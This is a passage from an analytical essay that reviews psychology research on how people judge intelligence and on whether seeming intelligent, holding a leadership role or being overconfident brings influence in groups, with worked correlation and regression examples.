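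That would explain why more intelligent judges were more accurate. Judges who were better at reading emotions or more satisfied with their lives were also more accurate, but all these relationships were weak. RiotIQ's *The good judge of intelligence*, a post on the forum of an intelligence-testing company, puts all the correlations at .23 or below, and a commenter there gives about .21 for the judge's own intelligence. That figure measures how strongly the judges' intelligence was related to their accuracy, not how accurate they were. It means that the more intelligent of two random judges would be the more accurate about 57% of the time. Empathy, openness and curiosity about other people made no difference. Neither did gender, although earlier research that Kleisner and colleagues cite had found women to be better judges than men. Most of the judges were students, many of them in psychology,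 who may know more than most people about what to look for.

Differences between judges are easy to overestimate. In *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces*, 89 people each judged the intelligence of 30 faces. Their accuracies averaged .13 and ranged from −.44 to .46. Chance alone would have produced a range about as wide if all 89 had been equally good judges, because a correlation across 30 faces typically differs from its true value by about .18. As in Heine and colleagues' experiment, the more accurate judges were better at perceiving emotions, so not all the variation was due to chance. Still, a group can't expect to find one member who judges people reliably enough to replace everyone else's judgment.

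### Does trying to look intelligent work?

People can control some of the cues that others use to judge their intelligence. Murphy, Hall and Smith Lebeau (*Who's smart*, 2001) asked 211 college students how very intelligent people behave in conversation, and the students expected them to keep a steady gaze and talk with their hands. Anyone who shares these beliefs could behave this way to seem intelligent, and if that worked, judges would find it harder to tell who really was.

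*Appearing smart* (Murphy, 2007) tested how well people can judge intelligence. Participants had a videotaped discussion with a partner, and Murphy told some of them beforehand to try to appear intelligent. All participants took an intelligence test. Other people later watched the videos and estimated each participant's IQ, while researchers coded the participants' behavior. The experiment had 182 participants and 28 coded behaviors, according to *How to Look Smarter* (Shellenbarger, 2015), a *Wall Street Journal* article that draws on Murphy's account.

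The people who tried to appear intelligent seemed more intelligent to those watching the videos, but not to their conversation partners. Their IQ was also easier to judge than the IQ of people given no instruction.

People who try to look smart can both seem smarter and become easier to judge if trying helps the more able people most. Suppose judges would normally estimate three people's IQs at 100, 105 and 110, in the correct order but with a good deal of random error. If trying adds 5 points to each estimate, all three look smarter but are as easy to rank as before. If it adds nothing for the least able person, 5 points for the next and 10 for the most able, the estimates become 100, 110 and 120. The differences are now twice as large, so random error is less likely to reverse the order. Murphy's explanation, as Shellenbarger reports it, is that trying to look smart exposed what people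 didn't know and magnified other signs of low ability.

Looking at the other person while speaking was the one behavior that did everything a faker could want. Participants could do it on purpose, and it raised their ratings. It was also a valid cue, since people with higher IQs did it more. Sitting up straight raised ratings too, according to Shellenbarger. But participants also put on a serious face and avoided touching their hair or face, which did nothing for their ratings. The judges preferred people who looked relaxed and self-assured, spoke clearly in an expressive voice, and nodded and gestured in response to their partner. (How far confidence by itself can win influence is a separate question, which other experiments address.)

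Whether other tactics work depends on what other evidence the audience has. Shellenbarger describes studies in which glasses made strangers seem more intelligent and a middle initial led people to expect a better performance in a quiz. Long and complicated words made readers think the writer was less intelligent. Readers can notice when a writer has used a difficult word badly, whereas a middle initial gives them nothing to check.

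Partners may have been less impressed by the act than the judges were because they could test what the other person said by replying to it. But each participant had only one partner, and one person's rating contains more random error than the average of several judges' ratings. The act could have had the same effect on partners, with random error making it too hard to detect.

People who want to lead a group are in much the same position as the participants whom Murphy told to appear intelligent. If they all try, the boost to their ratings largely cancels out, and their real differences may even become easier to see. Observers are more likely to be misled when only some people try, because they would then compare those people's best performance with other people's ordinary behavior.

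### Agreement is not accuracy

People agree with one another about who is intelligent much more than their judgments agree with test scores, so a widely shared reputation for intelligence may still be inaccurate. Bratko and colleagues cite a correlation of .52 between people's ratings of themselves and their close acquaintances' ratings of them, although each correlated only about .3 with measured intelligence. If the two sets of ratings had agreed only because both reflected what the test measures, they would have correlated at about .32 × .29, or .09.

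The rest of the agreement must have another source. Acquaintances may adopt a person's self-assessment, or both may rely on school grades or a confident manner. Both may also be responding to real abilities that the test doesn't measure, such as practical judgment. In Bratko and colleagues' data, twins' estimates of their parents' intelligence correlated at .60, and identical twins agreed no more than fraternal ones. The twins, aged 15 to 22, had grown up watching the same parents and presumably talking about them.

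Strangers agree about who looks intelligent without talking to one another, but their agreement doesn't show that they are right. In the Prague experiment, men's and women's average ratings of how intelligent the faces looked correlated at .88, yet the ratings of women's faces were unrelated to the women's test scores. If five group members independently conclude that Maria is the cleverest, they may all have noticed the same thing about her that has nothing to do with intelligence.

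### How much of a reputation can test scores explain?

At a correlation of .30, test scores account for 9% of the variation in perceived intelligence. At .38, the correlation for films with sound, they account for 14%. Unreliable measurement lowers both correlations. If the tests have a reliability of .88, the average in Judge and colleagues' meta-analysis, and the ratings have a reliability of about .80, the corrected correlations are .36 and .45, and the shares rise to 13% and 21%. Even at the higher figure, test scores leave about four fifths of the variation in perceived intelligence unexplained.

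Perceived intelligence can differ from test scores without being wrong. A reasoning test doesn't measure everything people mean by intelligence, and someone who explains things well or knows a lot may deserve a reputation for intelligence despite an average score. But some of the difference is plainly error, because attractiveness strongly influences ratings and has little connection with ability.

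The corrected correlations of .36 and .45 are at least as high as the .32 that complete mediation requires, so ability could affect leadership entirely through reputation. But if same-rater bias has inflated the .60, complete mediation would require .53, which is higher than either correlation. Ability would then also have to help people become leaders in some other way, perhaps by letting them solve the group's problem. None of these accuracies was measured in a group that was choosing a leader, so the comparison isn't enough to establish which possibility is correct.

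Measured ability contributes little to the high correlation between perceived intelligence and leadership. If people judge intelligence with an accuracy of .36, holding test scores constant lowers that correlation only from .60 to .58. When the correlation is first discounted for same-rater bias, it falls from .36 to .32. Among people with identical test scores, those seen as intelligent would still be considerably more likely to lead.

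## Does seeming intelligent bring leadership, or does leadership make people seem intelligent?

A group may pick someone to lead because she seems intelligent, or it may decide she is intelligent after watching her lead. Rubin and colleagues favored the first explanation. Earlier studies had found that intelligence and self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behavior to how others react, both predict who becomes leader in a small group. Rubin and colleagues proposed that both traits lead to leadership by giving a person a reputation for intelligence.

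But nobody randomly assigned the students in the assessment center a reputation for intelligence or a leadership role, so the model's good fit is poor evidence of which caused which.

### Two models, one set of correlations

Suppose measured intelligence correlates at .30 with perceived intelligence and at .19 with leadership, and perceived intelligence correlates at .60 with leadership. These numbers are only an illustration, because the .60 and .19 are corrected for unreliable measurement and the .30 is not.

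In the first model, ability gives people a reputation and reputation makes them leaders. If ability has no other route, it should correlate with leadership at .30 × .60, or .18, which is almost exactly the .19 that researchers found. Regression, which estimates the effect of one quantity while holding another constant, leads to the same conclusion. The weight for measured intelligence is

(.19 − .30 × .60) / (1 − .30²) = .01 / .91 ≈ .01

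and the weight for perceived intelligence is .60. Someone whose reputation is one standard deviation higher would be .60 of a standard deviation higher in leadership, and ability would add next to nothing beyond that.

In the second model, ability helps people a little to become leader, with a weight of .19, and leading then makes them look intelligent. Group members also notice some of each person's ability directly. The weight of leadership on the intelligence rating is

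(.60 − .30 × .19) / (1 − .19²) = .54 / .96 ≈ .56

and the weight of measured intelligence on the rating is .19. These weights reproduce the original correlations. Perceived intelligence correlates with leadership at .56 + .19 × .19, which is .60, and with measured intelligence at .19 + .56 × .19, which is .30.

The second model fails in its stricter version, in which group members learn about ability only by seeing who leads. Test scores would then correlate with perceived intelligence at .19 × .60, or .11, far below .30. Hardly anyone would defend this version, though, since strangers can judge intelligence to some extent from a film of someone talking.

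Changing the inputs does not help choose between the models. The table varies the accuracy of reputations and, in the last row, replaces .60 with .36, the value left after an average discount for same-rater bias.

| Measured with perceived intelligence | Perceived intelligence with leadership | If reputation comes first: weight of reputation on leadership | Weight of measured intelligence on leadership | If leadership comes first: weight of leadership on reputation | Weight of measured intelligence on reputation |
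|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | .60 | .59 | .07 | .58 | .09 |
| .30 | .60 | .60 | .01 | .56 | .19 |
| .40 | .60 | .62 | −.06 | .54 | .30 |
| .30 | .36 | .33 | .09 | .31 | .24 |

The negative weight in the third row would mean that, among people who seem equally intelligent, those with higher measured intelligence are slightly less likely to lead. That could be true, but a weight so close to zero could just as easily come from mixing corrected and uncorrected correlations.

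The truth may also lie between the two models, with reputation and leadership feeding each other. Call the effect of reputation on leadership *a*, and call any effect of ability that bypasses reputation *c*. Leading a group for half an hour doesn't change anyone's reasoning ability, so the correlation between test scores and leadership has to come from these two routes:

.19 = .30*a* + *c*

If *c*, the effect of intelligence on leadership other than through reputation, is zero, then *a*, the effect of reputation on leadership, is .63. If *c* is .10, perhaps because able people solve the group's problem and others follow the solution, *a* drops to .30. If *c* is .19, *a* is zero. One equation cannot determine two unknowns, so the correlations are compatible with anything from no effect of reputation to a very strong one. Any part of the .60 correlation between reputation and leadership that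 isn't due to reputation's effect would come from leadership's effect on reputation, or from something that raises both. Talking a great deal could account for the whole correlation if it correlated at about .77 with each, because .77 × .77 is roughly .60.

### What people expect a leader to be like

Leading could make someone look intelligent because people already believe leaders are intelligent. Psychologists call a mental picture of the typical leader a prototype. In *A Test of Leadership Categorization Theory*, Lord, Foti and De Vader (1984) examined the traits people associate with eleven kinds of leader, including business, military, religious and sporting leaders. Intelligence was the most typical trait overall.

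Judge and colleagues took the higher correlation for ratings as support for implicit leadership theory, the view that people judge leaders by comparing them with a prototype. If so, the .60 partly measures what raters believe about leaders in general, so one should be careful about treating it as the effect of a reputation.

People make similar inferences about whole groups. Koenig and Eagly (2014) describe how the behavior people see in a role shapes the traits they attribute to groups overrepresented in that role. If most of the managers a person meets are men, the person may come to think that men in general have a manager's qualities. This research concerns group stereotypes, so it is only an analogy for how people judge an individual leader.

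The prototype could explain either direction. A group that expects leaders to be intelligent has a reason to choose a member who looks intelligent, and also a reason to credit whoever is leading with intelligence. Antonakis (2009), in *Predictors of leadership*, includes both in one theory. Some traits make a leader more effective through real skills, while others help someone get chosen only because observers associate them with leadership. If the organization does well once the leader is in place, observers assume that the leader has the traits success requires.

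### How much could come from using the same raters?

As a simplified case, suppose a rater likes some colleagues more than others for reasons unrelated to their real qualities, and this liking accounts for the same share of the variation in the ratings of intelligence and of leadership. This halo effect would add that share to the correlation between the two ratings. Liking would have to account for 24% of the variation in each rating to raise the correlation from .36 to .60, and for 41% to raise it to .60 from .19, the figure for test scores.

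The first seems quite possible. One judge's ratings of aviation cadets' intelligence, reported by Thorndike, correlated at .51 with the same judge's ratings of their physique, which suggests that an undiscriminating rater could reach even 41%. But researchers usually average several members' ratings, and averaging four leaves only a quarter of the variance from private liking.

Averaging ratings and using separate raters do not remove impressions that all the raters share. So as long as the raters know who led, neither method weakens the effect of the leader prototype on their ratings.

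Most raters probably did know. *Investigating the role of personal attributes in leadership emergence* (1995), a thesis, reports that research on emergence has often measured group members' perceptions of one another after a single exercise. The thesis tried to improve on this by putting 173 undergraduates through two tasks, one competitive and one cooperative, with different group members each time. After each task, members rated and ranked one another on leadership and other attributes. Trained observers separately coded each person's leadership behavior and ranked the members.

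Trained observers consistently identified as leaders the same members whom others in the group saw as having a typical leader's traits. The observers were not members of the groups, which counts against private liking as the whole explanation. Dominance and intelligence were related to the coded behavior as well as to members' opinions, so people with these qualities did seem to lead more. But the members rated one another's traits after the task, and the observers had watched the same discussion, so someone who took charge would have impressed both.

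Because people switched groups between tasks, ratings of their intelligence from the first group could be compared with their leadership in the second, whose members hadn't seen them lead. A correlation could not result from raters having already seen who led the second group. It would still not prove that a reputation for intelligence caused the leadership, since a talkative person is likely to be talkative in both groups.

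### Handing out the role at random

Experiments can assign the role of leader at random to test whether leading makes people seem more intelligent. Leaders and followers then have the same ability on average, so any consistent difference in how others rate them must come from the role or from what it lets them do.

Ronald Humphrey's *How Work Roles Influence Perception* (1985) tested whether holding a leadership role makes people seem more intelligent. Humphrey openly assigned participants at random to be managers or clerks in a simulated office. For about two hours, the managers did fairly skilled work and directed the clerks, who did repetitive tasks and had little say in them. Although everyone had seen that the roles were assigned by chance, the clerks rated their managers as more intelligent, more assertive and better at leading than their fellow clerks. The managers likewise rated one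 another above the clerks.

Humphrey's managers had both a title and more demanding work, so the experiment can't show whether people responded to the title or to the work they saw the managers do. The managers were also appointed, and could give orders that an informal leader can't. Even so, the experiment is direct evidence that holding a leadership position raises other people's estimates of a person's intelligence.

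*The Correspondence Bias* (Russell, 1992) reviews the quiz-game experiment that Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz published in 1977. They paired university students and randomly made one student in each pair the questioner and the other the contestant. The questioner wrote ten challenging general-knowledge questions, and the contestant answered an average of four correctly. Contestants then rated their own general knowledge well below average and the questioner's well above it. Observers rated the contestants as average and the questioners as exceptional.

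The questioners rated both people as about average. They knew how many subjects they had avoided, but everyone else saw only ten things the questioner knew. Ross and colleagues compared this to teachers, who can display their knowledge and hide the gaps in it, while their students can't. An informal leader who steers the discussion toward topics they know well has some of the same advantage.

### What the quiz experiments can support

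Psychologists have argued ever since about whether the observers made a mistake and, if so, what it was. Some of the ratings may have been insincere. *Social roles, social norms, and Self-presentation in the quiz effect* (1996), an Australian study that replicated the result, proposes that contestants rate the questioner above themselves partly out of modesty. That may well be true, but it can't explain why observers also rated the questioner higher, since they had no performance of their own to be modest about.

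The difficulty of the questions matters too. In the original experiment, pairs of women happened to use harder questions than pairs of men, and the gap between the ratings of questioner and contestant was larger in the women's pairs. Russell also points out that students spend years in schools where the pass mark is 50%, so four out of ten looks like a poor result however hard the questions are.

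Russell tested both ideas on 100 students, who watched a quiz and rated the questioner and the contestant. Some students learned that the questioner had written the questions, and others that the experimenter had supplied them. The contestant got either four or six right. When the experimenter had supplied the questions and the contestant got six right, the questioner no longer seemed to know more than the contestant. So the role appears to raise ratings largely by giving the questioner a better chance to look good, and to do little without that advantage.

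The results are less clear when people learn about the advantage only after the quiz. In an experiment by Davies in 1985, the effect disappeared if participants knew beforehand that someone else had supplied the questions, but only shrank if they found out afterward. Hui and Ip reported in 1989 that finding out afterward made no difference, but that the effect shrank when participants heard that the contestant had beaten the questioner in a later written quiz. Both experiments suggest that a reputation can persist after people learn that the evidence for it was worthless, and the second suggests that new evidence of ability does more to correct it.

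Walker, Christenfeld and Vul defend the observers in *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist*. Someone who can write ten hard questions has shown some knowledge, and it is reasonable to give credit for that after allowing for the help the role provides. Their five studies found that observers do make this allowance and estimate the role's advantage surprisingly well. Even so, the original observers must have allowed too little for the role, however sensibly they reasoned. They rated questioners higher on average, although random assignment had made questioners and contestants equally knowledgeable on average. For leadership, it matters little whether the mistake is one of logic or of calibration, because either would give the leader an undeserved reputation.

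A more serious limitation is that this reputation may be narrow. When Sumpton and Gregson repeated the quiz in 1981, they also asked for ratings of knowledge in areas the quiz hadn't covered, and the questioner and contestant were rated almost the same in those areas. People seem to have given credit mainly for the knowledge they had seen. General knowledge is not reasoning ability, so the quiz alone is weak evidence that leading makes people look intelligent. Humphrey's office study is better evidence because its participants rated intelligence itself.

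Leading probably explains some of the .60, but it would be surprising if it explained nearly all of it, because the effect would have to be large. In the leadership-first model, the weight of leadership on reputation is .56. In a group of five with one leader and four equal followers, leading would therefore raise a person's intelligence rating by 1.4 standard deviations, or 21 points on a scale like that of IQ. If leadership is instead a matter of degree and follows a bell curve, the most leader-like of the five would still need a boost of about 12 points over the others. A questioner who controls every topic may get a boost that large, judging by the quiz observers' ratings of "exceptional" and "average". In a leaderless discussion, anyone can interrupt or change the subject, so the boost is presumably smaller.

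### Credit for success

A leader's reputation can also rise because the group did well, even if the leader had nothing to do with it. Antonakis bases this claim partly on an experiment by Rush, Thomas and Lord (1977), in which students read a short description of a supervisor and then filled in a standard questionnaire about the supervisor's behavior. They gave more favorable answers when they read that the department was performing well. The students had never seen the supervisor, so they must have inferred the behavior from the department's performance.

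Barry Staw (1975), in *Attribution of the "Causes" of Performance*, found that being told how well a group performed affects how even its own members describe it. Small groups estimated a company's sales and earnings from financial data, and Staw then told some of them, at random, that they had done well and others that they had done badly. Members of groups told they had done well remembered more cohesion, better communication and stronger motivation than members of groups told they had done badly.

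These experiments concern leadership behavior and the quality of teamwork. An effect on perceived intelligence would be consistent with their results, but it would have to be tested separately. The effect also depends on people hearing whether the group succeeded or failed, and in many leaderless discussions members rate one another without learning how well the group did. It is therefore likely to matter more for established leaders, such as executives and politicians, than for the groups studied in most research on leader emergence.

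### Impressions formed before anyone leads

To show that reputation comes first, researchers need impressions from people who don't know who became leader. They can get these from elections by asking strangers to judge photographs of candidates they have never heard of. Antonakis and Jacquart (2010), in *The Far Side of Leadership*, review this research, which began with a 2005 study by Alexander Todorov and colleagues. Participants saw the faces of the winner and the runner-up in races for the US Congress and rated them on seven traits, including competence, intelligence and honesty. The researchers discarded ratings of politicians the participant recognized. The candidate who looked more competent had won about 70% of the time, and the difference in apparent competence correlated at .44 with the margin of victory. Judgments of competence predicted the winner even when participants saw the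 photographs for only one second.

Winners get more publicity, so their faces might have seemed familiar even to people who didn't consciously recognize them. To rule this out, John Antonakis and Olaf Dalgas (2009) asked Swiss students to judge how competent the candidates from past French parliamentary elections looked. The students had been in their early teens when the elections were held. The researchers also used only races the incumbent had lost, so the winners had not already become famous or practiced at looking like a politician by serving in parliament. The candidate who looked more competent had won 72% of the time.

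They then showed the same pairs to 681 children between 5 and 13, who had just played a game about sailing from Troy to Ithaca, and asked which person they would want as captain of their boat. The children picked the election winner in 71% of races. They can't have known anything about the candidates, and they picked the loser in the same pairs as adults did.

In these studies, the people who judged the faces were not the voters, and their impressions could not have come from knowing who won, so the usual objections to the .60 don't apply. But the results still don't prove that seeming intelligent makes people leaders. The children chose a captain without rating anyone's intelligence. In Todorov's data, only perceived competence still predicted the election results when the analysis included all seven traits, so looking intelligent added nothing detectable to looking competent. The two impressions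 are so similar that ratings of them may be hard to separate, which leaves the role of perceived intelligence unclear.

Looking competent doesn't always win votes. A study of Finnish elections found that candidates with babyish faces looked less competent but did no worse at the polls, and in one sample did better. In other research, Japanese and American participants agreed about the traits of politicians from both countries, but they relied on different traits to guess who would win, and could pick the winners only in their own country. Voters may simply like certain faces and judge them competent as a result.

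Antonakis and Jacquart also argue that appearance matters more when people see a leader only from a distance. Voters seldom meet the candidates, while members of a small group hear one another think aloud, so someone who looks competent but talks nonsense will presumably lose the advantage quite fast. The election studies show that a first impression can predict who leads, but they are a poor guide to how strongly it does so in a committee.

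### A design that could separate the explanations

A better study of small groups would collect intelligence ratings before the groups meet, from people who don't rate leadership. Each participant would take an intelligence test and then be filmed alone, explaining something. Strangers would watch the films and rate how intelligent each participant seems. The participants would then work in leaderless groups and nominate leaders without having seen the films or the ratings.

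The two explanations predict different results. Suppose the strangers' ratings correlate at .38 with test scores, as ratings of films with sound did in Borkenau and Liebler's experiment. If leadership comes first, and real ability is the only link between how people come across on film and who later leads, the ratings should correlate with leadership at only about .38 × .19, or .07. If reputation comes first, the correlation depends on how closely the strangers' impressions match those that group members form early on. If that match is .50, which is a guess, the correlation with leadership would be .50 × .60, or .30. With 200 people, chance typically moves a correlation by about .07, so the study could distinguish .07 from .30 fairly reliably. In practice it would need somewhat more people, because members of the same group don't behave independently of one another.

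The same study could also test whether leading makes people seem more intelligent. After the discussion, group members would rate one another's intelligence, and the researchers could check whether those who led were rated higher than the strangers' ratings and the test scores would predict. The researchers could also show new judges a recording of one member speaking and tell half of them that the group chose this person as leader. Both halves would see the same behavior, so any difference in their ratings would come from the label.

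A confident manner could explain even a correlation of .30 from the films. It might impress the strangers and separately help a person take over a discussion, without anyone in the group thinking about intelligence. To rule this out, researchers have to change what a group believes about a member's ability without changing the ability itself.

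## Can people gain influence by appearing able when they are not?

Sociologists began running expectation-states experiments in the 1960s. The researcher picks one of two strangers at random, tells both that this person is much better than the other at some task, and then counts how often each gives way when they disagree. The experiments take their name from the theory behind them, which holds that members of a group form expectations about who will contribute most and defer to that person.

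### Invented abilities and random scores

In *Multi-Characteristic Status Situations and the Determination of Power and Prestige Orders* (1970), Berger, Fisek and Crosbie recruited 160 male students from junior colleges. Two at a time, in separate rooms, the students took two twenty-question tests. One test supposedly measured "Meaning Insight" and asked which of two foreign words meant the same as an English word. The other supposedly measured "Relational Insight" and asked which of two Japanese characters had a given pronunciation. Neither ability exists, and the questions were vague enough that a student would believe almost any score.

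The two students then sat in booths and heard both sets of scores. The experimenter might announce that one had scored 18 and 19 out of 20 and the other 9 and 8, although a random draw had decided who got which scores. The experimenter also told them that people with high scores usually do well at the next task, which was to judge which of two patterns of small rectangles contained more white. The patterns contained equal amounts of white, so there was no right answer.

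For each of 25 slides, a student pressed a button to make a first choice, saw a light that supposedly showed his partner's choice, and then made a final decision. The experimenters controlled the lights and made the partner appear to disagree on 20 slides. They measured influence by counting how often a student kept his first choice on those 20.

| What the student had heard about the two tests | Kept his own answer | Gave way |
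|---|---|---|
| He scored high on both, his partner low on both | 82% | 18% |
| He scored high on both, his partner high on one | 72% | 28% |
| Each scored high on one | 66% | 34% |
| He scored high on one, his partner high on both | 62% | 38% |
| He scored low on both, his partner high on both | 53% | 47% |

The students in the top and bottom rows differed in ability only by chance, but those in the bottom row yielded more than twice as often. The rows in between suggest that people weigh everything they have heard about each other rather than simply sorting themselves into an expert and a novice. If the counts follow a bell curve, a random student from the top row kept more of his answers than a random student from the bottom row about 93% of the time.

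That is a much stronger effect than the 70% that corresponds to a correlation of .60, but the two aren't really comparable. Berger and colleagues made the difference in scores as large as they could while keeping it believable, and the students knew almost nothing else about each other. In a real group, members' reputations differ less, and people are also influenced by everything else they notice about each other.

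The researchers also dropped 35 of the 160 students from the analysis. Some had suspected a deception or misunderstood the instructions, some knew their partner, and some visibly belonged to an ethnic minority, which could have affected how much their partner deferred to them. Excluding people who doubt the scores could make the effect look larger than it is. Thye and Kalkhoff (2009), in *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees*, examined this problem in a meta-analysis of 28 such experiments, which had excluded between none and half of their subjects. Subjects generally gave way more often in experiments with more exclusions, but the meta-analysis detected no link between exclusions and the effect of expected ability. Two of the experiments excluded nobody and still found the effect.

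In all 28 experiments, people who expected to be the more able partner resisted influence more. The effect ranged from almost nothing to more than twice the average. It was larger when subjects had introduced themselves over closed-circuit television and smaller in a computerized version of the procedure. On average, subjects with no reason to think either partner was more able would keep their own answer about 63% of the time, so most people favor their own judgment to begin with.

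Researchers have continued to replicate the effect with even weaker evidence of ability. In *Constructing Stability* (Bianchi and Walker, 2026), women at an American university chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky and were then told they had a "Personal Response Style" called S2 or Q2. The researchers had invented both styles and assigned them at random. Participants saw evidence that S2 people had done well, and Q2 people badly, at ranking survival equipment for astronauts. They then judged black and white patterns or the meanings of unfamiliar words with a partner of the opposite style. On the pattern task, the fitted model implies that women labeled S2 kept their own answer about 79% of the time and those labeled Q2 about 49%.

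The label still mattered on a second task with a new partner, though less than before. Bianchi and Walker kept 100 of their 134 participants. All were White women, so that race and gender would not affect who deferred to whom. The university's ethics board approved the study in 2008, so the data may be much older than the paper.

The label also changed how participants saw their partner's personality. They rated an S2 partner as more assertive than a Q2 partner, and about one point more sure of herself on a seven-point scale. Every partner was a prerecorded actor, so participants probably inferred much of that assurance from the label. People may therefore see confidence in someone because they already believe that person is able, which complicates any study that relies on ratings of confidence.

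These experiments show that a reputation for ability can bring influence even when the reputation is unfounded. It was sensible for the students to give way, because an apparently trustworthy scientist had told them that their partner was better at the task. The experimenter supplied the reputation, whereas outside the laboratory people mostly have to create that impression themselves.

### Acting confident

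One way to appear able is to behave like someone who knows the answer. *Behavior, Expectations and Status* (2010) reports an experiment with ten conditions that controlled people's patterns of behavior instead of announcing test scores. Expectation-states theory predicted the results fairly well, accounting for about 72% of the variance. That figure measures how well the theory fitted the data, not how much influence a confident manner brings.

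In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *When Looking Like a Leader Derails the Group*, Connson Locke and Cameron Anderson had students sort job applications with a supervisor who was really working for the researchers. With half of the students he kept strong eye contact, made broad gestures and spoke loudly, and with the rest he spoke quietly and looked away. At the end he always proposed hiring the least qualified applicant and asked for the student's opinion. When he acted confidently, students rated him as more competent and offered less input on the decision.

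Because the supervisor made the same mistake in both conditions, a difference in ability can't explain the result. But he was already in charge, so the experiment shows that a confident leader meets less resistance, not that confidence gets someone chosen as leader. A person may also keep quiet around a loud supervisor just to avoid an argument.

The evidence from groups without a supervisor concerns people who are assertive by temperament. People who score high on the personality trait of dominance tend to gain influence, yet according to most theories of groups, being forceful is not enough and members also want ability. In *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?*, Anderson and Kilduff (2009) proposed that dominant people gain influence because their behavior makes them look able.

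Researchers tested this in two studies. In one, groups of students spent 45 minutes planning a business and then rated one another. In the other, described in O'Reilly's *People Are Swayed by a Dominant Personality*, groups of four solved mathematics problems from the GMAT, the entrance test for business schools. Fellow members, students watching from outside, and the research staff all rated dominant people as more competent, even when the researchers held actual ability constant. Because outsiders also gave dominant people higher ratings, liking within the group is an unlikely explanation.

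The researchers also counted behaviors that tend to signal competence. Dominant people showed more of these behaviors, and people who showed more of them received higher ratings. According to Management-Issues' *Survival of the loudest*, the most dominant quarter gave answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36%, although the two groups were equally competent.

Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts* adds that group members thought frequent speakers were the smartest even when those speakers had given more wrong answers than quieter people. But people who answer more often can give more wrong answers without being less accurate. If everyone is right 60% of the time, someone who answers 63 of 100 problems gives about 38 right answers and 25 wrong ones, while someone who answers 36 gives about 22 right and 14 wrong. Some of the first person's standing may reflect the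 extra correct answers they gave the group, even if those answers are weak evidence of how well they reason.

On 94% of the mathematics problems, the group's final answer was the first one anyone offered. This gives a large advantage to people who answer without hesitating. But if the first answer was usually right, the group had no reason to keep looking. To know how much influence was undeserved, one would need to know how often groups accepted a wrong first answer that another member could have corrected.

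Talking time may matter as much as confidence. In *Testing the babble hypothesis*, Neil MacLaren and colleagues (2020) found that people who spoke longer were more likely to emerge as leaders of small groups, even after accounting for intelligence, personality and gender. PsyPost covers the study in *New study finds people who speak more are more likely to be viewed as leaders*. Confident people also tend to talk more, so researchers studying natural groups can't easily separate the effects of confidence and talking time.

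### Overconfidence in pairs

Dominant people do not necessarily think they are especially able, so a more direct test compares people who overestimate their ability with people who judge it accurately. Cameron Anderson and Sebastien Brion did this in three studies, which later became part of *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence*, a 2012 paper with Don Moore and Jessica Kennedy.

In the first study in *Overconfidence and the Attainment of Status in Groups* (Anderson and Brion, 2010), 104 students rated the personalities of ten people from photographs, using ten items for each person. After each photograph, the students estimated their accuracy as a percentile among students at their university. The researchers already had scores for the people in the photographs, so they could calculate each student's real rank. They defined overconfidence as the part of a student's self-estimate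 that real rank did not predict.

The researchers then put the students into 52 pairs of strangers, who had to agree on ratings for five more people. Afterward, each student privately rated their partner's skill at the task and status in the pair. The status rating combined judgments of how much the partner had earned respect, influenced the decisions, led the discussion and contributed.

Overconfidence correlated at .42 with the partner's rating of competence and at .21 with status. Of two random students with the same real ability, the more overconfident would seem more competent to their partner about 64% of the time and have higher status about 57% of the time. In these pairs, overestimating one's ability predicted status about as well as a high test score predicts leadership in general. Because there were so few pairs, the true correlation with status could plausibly be between about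 .02 and .39.

Each extra percentile point of overconfidence raised the partner's estimate of the student's rank by about a third of a point. On average, partners would rank a student who overrated themselves by 30 points about 11 points higher than if the student had judged their own rank accurately.

Some of this confidence may have been justified. The accuracy test had a reliability of only .67, so it must have missed some real ability, which students may have known about. But this can't explain much. If self-estimates correlate at .30 with true ability, the confidence left over after removing the test's prediction would correlate with true ability at only about .10. If partners judged ability about as well as people usually do, with a correlation near .3, their ratings would correlate with this leftover confidence at about .03, far below the .42 that Anderson and Brion found.

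When the researchers held rated competence constant, the correlation between overconfidence and status fell from .21 to .02. They concluded that overconfident students gained status because they seemed competent. That is plausible, but the same partner rated both competence and status, so a halo effect could have produced a similar drop.

### Creating overconfidence with false feedback

Naturally overconfident people may differ from others in many ways, such as being more cheerful or sociable, so in their second study Anderson and Brion tried to create overconfidence in randomly chosen students. Another 80 students judged five photographs. The researchers then told half of them that they had got 37 of 50 ratings right, though nobody in the first study had got more than 26. They told the other half their true scores, which averaged 8.8. Each student judged five more photographs alone and then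 worked with a partner from the other group. The researchers told them not to share their scores.

Partners gave higher status ratings to students with false feedback, 4.74 against 4.10 on a seven-point scale. If the differences within pairs followed a bell curve, the student with false feedback was rated higher in about two thirds of pairs. The gap in rated competence was about as large, at roughly three quarters of a standard deviation.

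The experiment is weaker evidence that overconfidence causes influence than it seems, because the feedback did not work quite as the researchers intended. It lowered one group's confidence more than it raised the other's. The researchers had also told students how to interpret the scores, and 8 correct answers meant doing no better than random guessing, so the students who heard the truth mostly learned that they were very bad at the task. Their average estimate of their own rank fell from 61 to 57, while the average among students given false feedback rose only from about 62 to 63.

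The pairing created a further problem, because a student who thought he had been guessing and a partner who had heard that she was excellent rated each other. He may have rated her highly because he had lost faith in himself, and she may have rated him low because she compared him with her own supposed skill. Either would produce the result even if nobody displayed any confidence. Ratings from observers who knew nothing about the feedback would have settled this.

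The first study does not have this weakness, because the researchers gave nobody feedback and paired the students at random, so a student's overconfidence should not have been related to how the partner felt. Only the second study assigned confidence at random, however, so the two together make a better case than either does alone. There does not seem to be a large independent replication of the false-feedback experiment. One that added a third condition without feedback would show whether raising people's confidence has an effect of its own.

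### Fifteen weeks later

Talking to a stranger about photographs is a poor model of working life, where the benefits of overconfidence might disappear as people get to know each other. In their third study, Anderson and Brion followed 111 business students who worked in teams of four or five for 15 weeks. Each team studied a real organization, wrote a report and gave a presentation. At the start, they measured overconfidence by comparing students' ratings of their own academic ability with their university grades.

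At the end of the project, overconfidence correlated .19 with status and .29 with teammates' ratings of competence (reported as standardized weights, which equal correlations when there is only one predictor). Positive mood did not account for either result. The link with status was about as strong after 15 weeks as in the pairs of strangers, but teammates gave their ratings only once, so it could have been much stronger in the first week and weakened since.

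There is also less reason here to think the status was undeserved. Two students with the same grades can differ in how well they write, organize or speak in public, and the more confident one may have done more for the project. Anderson and Brion suggest that overconfident people may work harder at difficult tasks.

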